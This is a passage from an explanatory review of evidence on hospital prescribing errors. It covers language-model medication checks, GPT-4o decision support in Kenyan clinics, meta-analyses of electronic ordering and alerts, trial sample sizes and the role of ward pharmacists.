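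The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right action for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left alone, its review was fully right for 130 patients (46.9%).

Three quarters of the patients chosen for the test had a problem, so false alarms would be a bigger nuisance in everyday use, where problems are less common. If only one patient in ten had a problem, the same system would flag about 250 of every 1,000 patients, and 100 of those flagged would need action.

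The clinician and researchers traced the mistakes to 178 failures, of which 25 (14%) were factual errors. In the rest, the model mostly had the pharmacology right but misjudged the patient or how care works.

- It recommended stopping methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without suggesting a call to the specialist who had started it. Stopping could have brought back a serious disease.
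- It treated two strengths of the blood pressure drug ramipril as a duplicate. The patient needed both tablets to make up 3.75 mg.
- It recommended stopping amitriptyline at once in a 76-year-old woman, when the dose should come down gradually.

Retrieval would not help much with these, because the guidelines rarely explain that two tablets can make up one dose. Doctors' notes might help more. The clinician judged that following the advice would have caused no harm or only mild harm in 92% of the failures, and could have caused severe harm in one.

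The system did worse with older patients and those taking more medicines. Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Many hospital inpatients are at the higher end of that range.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added a button to its record system that sends a patient's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and prescribe without a doctor. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of Kenyan physicians to review 1,469 visits between July and September 2024 in which staff had used the button.

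The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered it a major concern in 37. Nearly half of the 115 involved an unsuitable drug, but only six involved a dose. The clinician followed the advice wholly or partly in 67 visits, so it reached the final record. A follow-up found no patient who was harmed by the advice. In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's first notes. The panel also found 362 visits in which the model gave helpful advice but the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan.

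The clinics then took part in a randomised trial, which the same team reports in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, which gave advice automatically as they typed. Between April and July 2025, 9,691 patients took part. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

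After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others.

Prescribing did not clearly differ either. The odds of using antibiotics correctly were 14% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 52% lower to 55% higher), and the odds of prescribing a malaria drug wrongly were 24% lower (83% lower to 243% higher). These ranges are so wide that the trial could have missed a large improvement or a large deterioration. Physicians who read 2,000 of the records rated the treatment plans as better with the tool, but they were judging what the clinicians had written, and the tool prompted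 clinicians to write more.

The error rates in these studies would not apply to a hospital ward. Only 1.5% of the trial's patients were over 55, most had infections, and few would have been taking a dozen drugs. Hospital pharmacists and nurses may also catch bad advice before the patient gets the drug. Clinicians would probably respond in a similar way, though, since the Kenyan staff ignored much good advice, as hospital doctors do with alerts. The trial's reviewers rated the tool's advice as safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 cases in which it had given its most serious warning. The clinicians followed it fully in 195. Fatigue may be part of the reason, but it is also easier for an expert to judge a written record than for a clinician to decide with the patient in the room.

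### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's advice without checking it enough to notice when it is wrong, as the Rotterdam residents did when they accepted an alert's wrong limit for valproic acid. Following wrong advice can make a sound order dangerous, while a prescriber who ignores correct advice leaves the patient no worse off than without the tool.

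In the Kenyan review, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the helpful advice. Much of the gap may come from clinicians keeping to their own decisions rather than being drawn to bad advice. When the team later audited the most serious cases, it found that in most of them the model had failed to flag something the clinician had already written, so clinicians counted as following the advice when they did what they had planned. Following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan, and in 62% of all visits clinicians changed nothing.

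If a model reviews Mrs Hall's orders and lists no problem with the enoxaparin, the pharmacist may be falsely reassured and check that order less carefully than usual. This could explain why the Singapore pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the model's help, although with six pharmacists it could also be chance. In the pooled experiments mentioned earlier, people did worse with an automatic aid than without one when the aid caught less than about 70% of signals. Only one of the five chatbots in the Chinese test reached 70%.

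Seeing a model's answers can influence experts too. The clinician in the NHS study saw the model's answers while judging the patients, and agreed with its decision to flag or not flag in 95.7% of cases. The model gave the same answer on repeated runs only 87.8% of the time. Normand and colleagues overstate the minimum effect of seeing the answers by taking it to be the gap between these two figures. A model that is right 93.5% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would give the same answer twice only 87.8% of the time, so an independent clinician could have agreed with it in up to 93.5% of cases. Some influence is still likely, and it matters most for the claim that the model missed nobody, because a problem that both the model and the clinician overlooked would not appear in the results.

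A model that wrongly objects to only a small share of sound orders can still lead doctors to spoil more orders than they fix, because sound orders far outnumber dangerous ones. If eight of 1,000 orders contain a serious error, a model might catch seven of them and wrongly object to 5% of the sound orders, or about 50. Doctors who act on half of the correct warnings fix three or four errors, but if they also change one in ten of the sound orders the model objected to, they spoil five. Most of the spoiled orders would be less dangerous than the errors the doctors fixed, but the hospital would have to check that.

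Ong and colleagues propose that the model write a note for the pharmacist, who reviews the patient's drugs anyway and decides whether to call the doctor. For hospitals with too few pharmacists, they suggest that the model screen the orders first and send pharmacists only those with a problem. Screening saves more time, but nobody would check the orders that the model had wrongly cleared. Pharmacists could also judge each order before opening the model's list, which takes longer but prevents a missing warning from discouraging them from checking.

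## Whether patients come to less harm

Hospitals usually record fewer prescribing errors after they replace paper orders with electronic ones. It is much harder to show that fewer patients are injured or die, or that patients go home sooner. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into a weighted average. They usually report a risk ratio, the rate of an event with the software divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 0.50 means the event happened half as often with the software, and 1 means no difference.

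### Errors, injuries, length of stay and deaths

*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) gives the most favourable result for injuries. It combined studies comparing electronic ordering with paper for adults in hospital. Sixteen studies counted errors, and six of them also counted preventable adverse drug events. Both fell by just over half. All six found fewer such events, with risk ratios from 0.17 to 0.81, the lowest of which matches the result from the Ghent intensive care unit. When any one study was left out, the average risk ratio stayed between 0.40 and 0.58.

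Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after it switched from paper to software, so the average includes the effect of any other improvements made in the meantime. Hospitals with the most errors before the switch improved most. Some of that improvement would happen without any software, because a hospital that counts unusually many errors in one period tends to count fewer in the next.

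The risk ratio for errors was 0.44 for systems with decision support and 0.51 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis therefore supports electronic ordering but provides little evidence on whether warnings help.

*Effect of Electronic Prescribing Strategies on Medication Error and Harm in Hospital* (Roumeliotis, Sniderman and Adams-Webber, 2019) pooled newer studies, published from 2007 to the start of 2018. Eleven of its 38 studies were randomised trials, none of which measured errors. Eight of the trials tested insulin calculators, so the review's randomised evidence on harm is mostly about blood sugar.

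Roumeliotis and colleagues also found, based on two studies, that adverse drug events of every kind fell by 48%. In the Boston figures, errors cause only 28% of drug injuries. So either the software also prevented many injuries that would not have been attributed to errors, or something else changed too.

*Electronic prescribing systems and their impact on patient safety in hospitals* (Gates, Raban and Westbrook, 2021) summarises the reviews for an Australian government agency. One is a meta-analysis by the same team, in which five studies gave a risk ratio of 1.22 for preventable injuries. The confidence interval runs from 82% fewer injuries to eight times as many, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from the result.

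The table gives risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals, except for length of stay.

| Review | Errors | Preventable adverse drug events | Length of stay | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuckols and colleagues | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.60) | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.71) | Not pooled | Not pooled |
| Roumeliotis and colleagues | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.46) | 0.55 (0.30 to 1.01) | 0.18 days shorter (1.42 shorter to 1.05 longer) | 0.97 (0.79 to 1.19) |
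| Review by the team of Gates and colleagues | Fell in 9 of 10 studies | 1.22 (0.18 to 8.38) | No clear change | No clear change |

Gates and colleagues also report one meta-analysis in which deaths fell. Across six studies of intensive care units, the risk ratio for death after the switch was 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99). If the software caused that fall by stopping errors, errors must have caused at least one in nine deaths before the switch. But in the Boston study, which included intensive care units, no preventable drug injury was fatal. The fall in deaths more likely came from other improvements in intensive care between the two periods.

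Randomised trials avoid this problem, and Colin and colleagues pooled only those. The 12 trials gave a pooled risk ratio for medication errors of 0.70 (0.51 to 0.97). The results differed widely, so the researchers dropped three trials and reported 0.85 for the other nine. The abstract gives the interval as 0.77 to 0.94, but the text gives it as 0.70 to 0.94. The abstract's interval is probably right, since 0.85 is in the middle of it.

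The trials differed widely. One tested barcodes for technicians who dispense drugs in Paris, another a tool for rehydrating small children, and another an online course for doctors. In the mycophenolate trial described earlier, the main outcome was treatment failure, which can happen without an error. A hospital can't learn what to expect from an ordering system by averaging such different trials. Even after dropping the three outliers, Colin and colleagues estimated that the result of a new trial could be anywhere from 34% fewer errors to 9% more. For adverse drug events, two trials gave a ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.10).

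Cochrane's *Interventions for reducing medication errors in adults in hospital settings* (2021) covers 65 studies of many kinds of intervention, but only two, with 88 participants, compared electronic ordering with paper. The odds of an error were 26% lower with electronic ordering, but the confidence interval ran from 69% lower to 79% higher. Cochrane rates this as moderate-certainty evidence that the systems "probably reduce medication errors", which is too strong a conclusion for an interval that wide. The plain-language summary says they probably also reduce adverse drug events, but the abstract gives no figure comparing injuries under electronic ordering with injuries under paper ordering.

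### Sixty-nine studies of alerts

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) looked only at alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. They searched for studies from January 2009 to September 2023 and added 19 from an earlier review. Two thirds of the studies were American, and about three quarters took place in hospitals or other specialist care. The studies differed too much for their results to be averaged, so they counted how many found an improvement.

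| Design | Studies | Better prescribing | Measured patient outcomes | Better patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 13 | 8 (62%) | 3 | 2 |
| Before-and-after or time series | 56 | 50 (89%) | 8 | 5 |
| All | 69 | 58 (84%) | 11 | 7 |

The abstract says that ten studies reported patient outcomes, but the text and tables list 11.

The success rate is lower among the randomised trials, as one would expect if weaker designs exaggerate the software's benefits. Counting successful studies also gives a small study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the improvement. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that studies with good results may have been more likely to be published.

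Results varied by type of alert. Alerts about drug interactions improved prescribing in five of ten studies, and alerts about the patient's condition in four of eight. Dose-range checks improved it in six of seven, but the seventh, the only randomised trial, found no effect. All four studies of allergy alerts found an improvement, but none was randomised.

Only two of the 13 trials clearly concealed allocation, four did not, and it was unclear whether the other seven did. Concealment means that the people enrolling participants cannot know which group the next one will join. Without it, they can steer particular doctors or patients into one group.

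Only 12 of the 56 other studies accounted for the time of year, usually by covering about a year on each side of the change. In the Scottish PROTECT study, prescribing errors were 63% more frequent in December than in August. A hospital that counted errors in December, installed alerts and counted again in August could therefore record a 39% fall even if the alerts had no effect.

There is little evidence on whether decision-support software reduces harm to patients. Of the seven studies that found a benefit, only two were randomised. One was the Dutch intensive care trial, where the warnings are unlikely to explain the shorter stays. The other, in Canadian primary care, found a lower risk of injury. Among the other five, one study found fewer falls and another found fewer long QT intervals, though a long QT interval is not itself an injury.

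Bell and colleagues single out one study as compelling. In it, fewer patients had kidney impairment after alerts about kidney function were introduced. Of the seven studies, it is the closest to Mrs Hall's case, but it was a time series without a randomised comparison.

Two studies found problems, one of them the Philadelphia hard-stop trial. In the other, surgical wound infections rose after a Greek hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery, though the researchers considered the new rate acceptable.

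Of the 69 studies, 58 did not measure patient outcomes. Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing benefits patients, but the data better support the warning in their discussion of limitations against assuming this.

### Why errors fall more than injuries

Suppose doctors make 1,000 prescribing errors. The software has rules for 60% of them, doctors heed 10% of the alerts, and staff would have caught half of the errors anyway. These percentages are invented, but the 10% is in line with the override rates reported earlier. The last column shows the result if doctors heed half of the alerts.

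| Step | 10% heeded | 50% heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors that trigger an alert | 600 | 600 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 60 | 300 |
| Of those, errors staff would have caught anyway | 30 | 150 |
| Errors newly prevented | 30 (3%) | 150 (15%) |
| Errors that still reach a patient (500 without the software) | 470 | 350 |

The 30 newly prevented errors are 3% of all the errors, but 6% of the 500 that would have reached a patient. If one error in 100 causes an injury, which is close to the rate with paper prescribing at the Sydney children's hospital, the 1,000 errors lead to ten injuries without the software and 9.4 with it. If doctors act on half of the alerts, injuries fall to seven.

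The calculation assumes that the software is no better at spotting the errors staff would catch than the ones they would miss. But the software and staff probably catch many of the same errors, since a nurse and a dose check would both notice an order for a gram of lorazepam. If staff would have caught 80% of the errors that doctors corrected, the software would prevent only 12 additional errors instead of 30.

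So far, injuries fall by about the same proportion as errors, or a little less. The much larger falls in total errors come mostly from procedural errors. Suppose 740 of the 1,000 errors are procedural, as on the Sydney adult wards, and that required fields and legible text prevent 80% of those, while alerts prevent 6% of the 260 clinical errors. Total errors then fall by 61%, but clinical errors, which are the most likely to injure someone, fall by only 6%.

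Real systems can do better than that. Gates and colleagues report that errors fell by about 60% on the Sydney adult wards that switched, mainly because procedural errors became less common. Errors that could have caused moderate to serious harm fell by 44%.

The difference between the two largest meta-analyses fits this explanation. Nuckols and colleagues left out incomplete and illegible orders and, where they could, errors with almost no potential for harm. They found that errors and injuries fell by nearly the same proportion. Roumeliotis and colleagues included studies that counted incomplete prescriptions, and found that errors fell by 76% and preventable injuries by 45%.

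### How many patients a trial would need

Even a worthwhile reduction in injuries is hard to detect, because prescribing errors rarely injure anyone in a way that reviewers can confirm. On paper charts, Westbrook and colleagues found 0.79 harmful errors per 100 admissions. The usual formula for the number of admissions needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

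Here p₁ is the share of admissions with an injury without the software, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

If the software halves injuries, p₁ is 0.0079 and p₂ is 0.00395. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.01177 ÷ 0.0000156, or about 5,900 admissions in each group. Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 44,300 in each group, because the difference between p₁ and p₂ is much smaller and the formula divides by its square. The Sydney trial, with about 4,000 admissions in all, was too small to detect even a halving.

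Better detection of injuries would help as much as a larger trial. Westbrook and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 3.8 injuries per 100 admissions before electronic ordering and 2.2 after it. Its researchers read children's records while the children were in hospital and interviewed staff soon after each error, so they could learn things that nobody had written down. They also included intensive care and errors in giving drugs, which accounts for part of the higher rate. The table shows how many admissions a trial would need in each group at both rates.

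| True fall in injuries | 0.79 per 100 admissions | 3.8 per 100 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,900 | 1,200 |
| 30% (half of alerts heeded, in the example above) | 18,600 | 3,800 |
| 20% | 44,300 | 9,000 |
| 6% (a tenth of alerts heeded) | 531,000 | 107,000 |

If alerts work as poorly as in the first version of the example, no realistic trial could measure their effect on injuries.

These sample sizes are still too low, because the rate of 0.79 per 100 admissions counts errors and some children suffered more than one. With paper prescribing, 14 harmful errors affected 11 children, or 0.62 children per 100 admissions. At that rate, the sample size needed to detect a halving rises from 5,900 to about 7,500.

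Hospitals also introduce software ward by ward, and patients on the same ward are treated by the same doctors in similar ways, so each additional patient on a ward adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of admissions per ward and ρ measures how alike a ward's patients are. With 500 admissions per ward and a ρ of only 0.002, the trial must be about twice as large. A stepped-wedge trial can offset some of this increase by comparing each ward with itself before and after the software arrives.

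Another obstacle is the work needed to judge injuries. For each of the 172 Sydney children whose cases went to a panel, researchers wrote a detailed report on the illness, the error, the other drugs and the test results. The panels met 12 times, and the process, slowed by the pandemic, lasted from 2019 to 2021. The panels never reviewed the one-year sample, also for lack of resources.

### Ward pharmacists

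Doctors dismiss most alerts but usually act on a pharmacist's advice. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* covers 145,574 new or changed orders at a Rotterdam hospital in June 2021. Pharmacy technicians checked every order that triggered an alert and passed 1,914 to a pharmacist, who found 448 errors. Of the 417 that the researchers could follow up, staff corrected 94% within 24 hours. Earlier studies found correction rates of 71% to 81% in hospitals with electronic ordering and decision support, and up to 90% where pharmacists also worked on the wards.

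The pharmacists in Rotterdam relied on the software to find the errors, so this is evidence for combining pharmacists with software. Technicians removed most of the false alarms, and about 23% of the orders that reached a pharmacist contained an error. But the researchers counted only errors that had triggered an alert and got past the technician's check. More than half of the 417 errors were duplicates, and reviewers rated the correction of 26 as having a major impact or preventing a death.

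The evidence that pharmacists prevent injuries is no stronger than the evidence that software does. Most of the evidence on pharmacists concerns medication reconciliation, in which someone compares a patient's hospital orders with the medicines taken at home. According to Cochrane, the odds of an error were 79% lower when pharmacists did this than when other professionals did. The odds of an adverse drug event were 34% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 27% lower to more than double. Deaths and length of stay hardly differed.

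Pharmacists also affect how much a hospital gains from alerts. In the example above, doctors correct 60 errors after an alert. If staff would have caught 90% of those anyway, the software prevents six more errors than staff would have alone, but if they would have caught only 10%, it prevents 54 more. A hospital with few pharmacists, or none at night, therefore has more to gain from the same software. A hospital that installs it and then cuts pharmacists could end up worse off.

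The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists on high-risk clinical wards reduce prescribing errors, evidence review finds* (2023) describes a Dutch review of 19 studies that concluded pharmacists reduce errors on high-risk wards. The reviewers warned that the pharmacists' help can hide doctors' lack of drug knowledge without correcting it. Software can do the same if it corrects a dose before the doctor learns why it was wrong.

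According to *Hospital-wide interventions for reducing or preventing in-hospital prescribing errors* (2025), error rates in routine care "remain largely unchanged" despite successful trials. This is the review's premise, and its abstract gives no measurements to support it. The reviewers found only 14 studies of measures covering all of a hospital's adult inpatients, five of which tested technology such as electronic ordering. They say most research has studied particular groups of patients, and a measure that works on one ward may have little effect on the rate across a hospital. The claim that error rates have barely changed is hard to test, because no recent count from hospitals with electronic systems matches EQUIP in size and method.

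### Whether fewer errors are benefit enough

Some would say that hospitals need not wait for proof that the software reduces injuries. No trial is needed to show that a tenfold overdose of digoxin is dangerous, and a trial would need nearly 90,000 admissions to detect a 20% fall in injuries. Even errors that harm nobody take up staff time, because someone has to notice them and ring the doctor.

A small risk per error can also add up to many injuries. AHRQ PSNet describes an analysis of errors in giving drugs, in which 7.5% of potential adverse drug events caused harm. The researchers calculated that a 700-bed hospital would still have more than 4,000 preventable injuries a year. That figure looks far too high, because at the Boston rate of about 1.7 preventable injuries per 100 admissions, a hospital would need about 230,000 admissions a year to reach it. But even a few hundred injuries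 a year would be worth preventing.

The main objection is that measures can reduce errors without reducing injuries. In *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, a randomised trial with 3,491 patients at one hospital, an electronic tool reduced mismatches between patients' home medicines and their prescriptions but had no effect on adverse drug events, emergency visits or readmissions in the 30 days after discharge. *Effect of Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Admission on 30-Day Returns to Hospital* reports a trial in which reconciling medicines on arrival made no difference to return visits, drug injuries, length of stay or deaths among patients who were at least 85 or took more than ten medicines.

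Cochrane pooled three smaller studies with 1,336 patients and found a more favourable result, with reconciliation lowering the odds of an adverse drug event by 62% (20% to 82%). The larger trial of the electronic tool makes an effect of that size doubtful, at least for software. OPERAM and SENATOR add to the doubt, since neither found that advice on older patients' medicines clearly prevented drug-related harm.

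Nuckols and colleagues found two studies in which medication errors rose after the switch to electronic ordering, but preventable injuries fell. They suggest that the systems may have added low-risk errors, such as duplicate orders from order sets, while preventing dangerous ones, or that errors became easier to find. A hospital that judged either system by its error count would have rejected software that was probably protecting patients.

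Fewer errors are therefore the strongest evidence of less harm when the errors cause injury in a direct and well-understood way. Mrs Hall's double dose of enoxaparin could make her bleed, and software that stops such a dose with few drawbacks does not need its own trial. A nurse or family doctor will often correct a missing route or an outdated list of home medicines before it causes harm. Alerts about these errors still take up the hospital doctor's attention, which may make the doctor more likely to miss the warning about enoxaparin.
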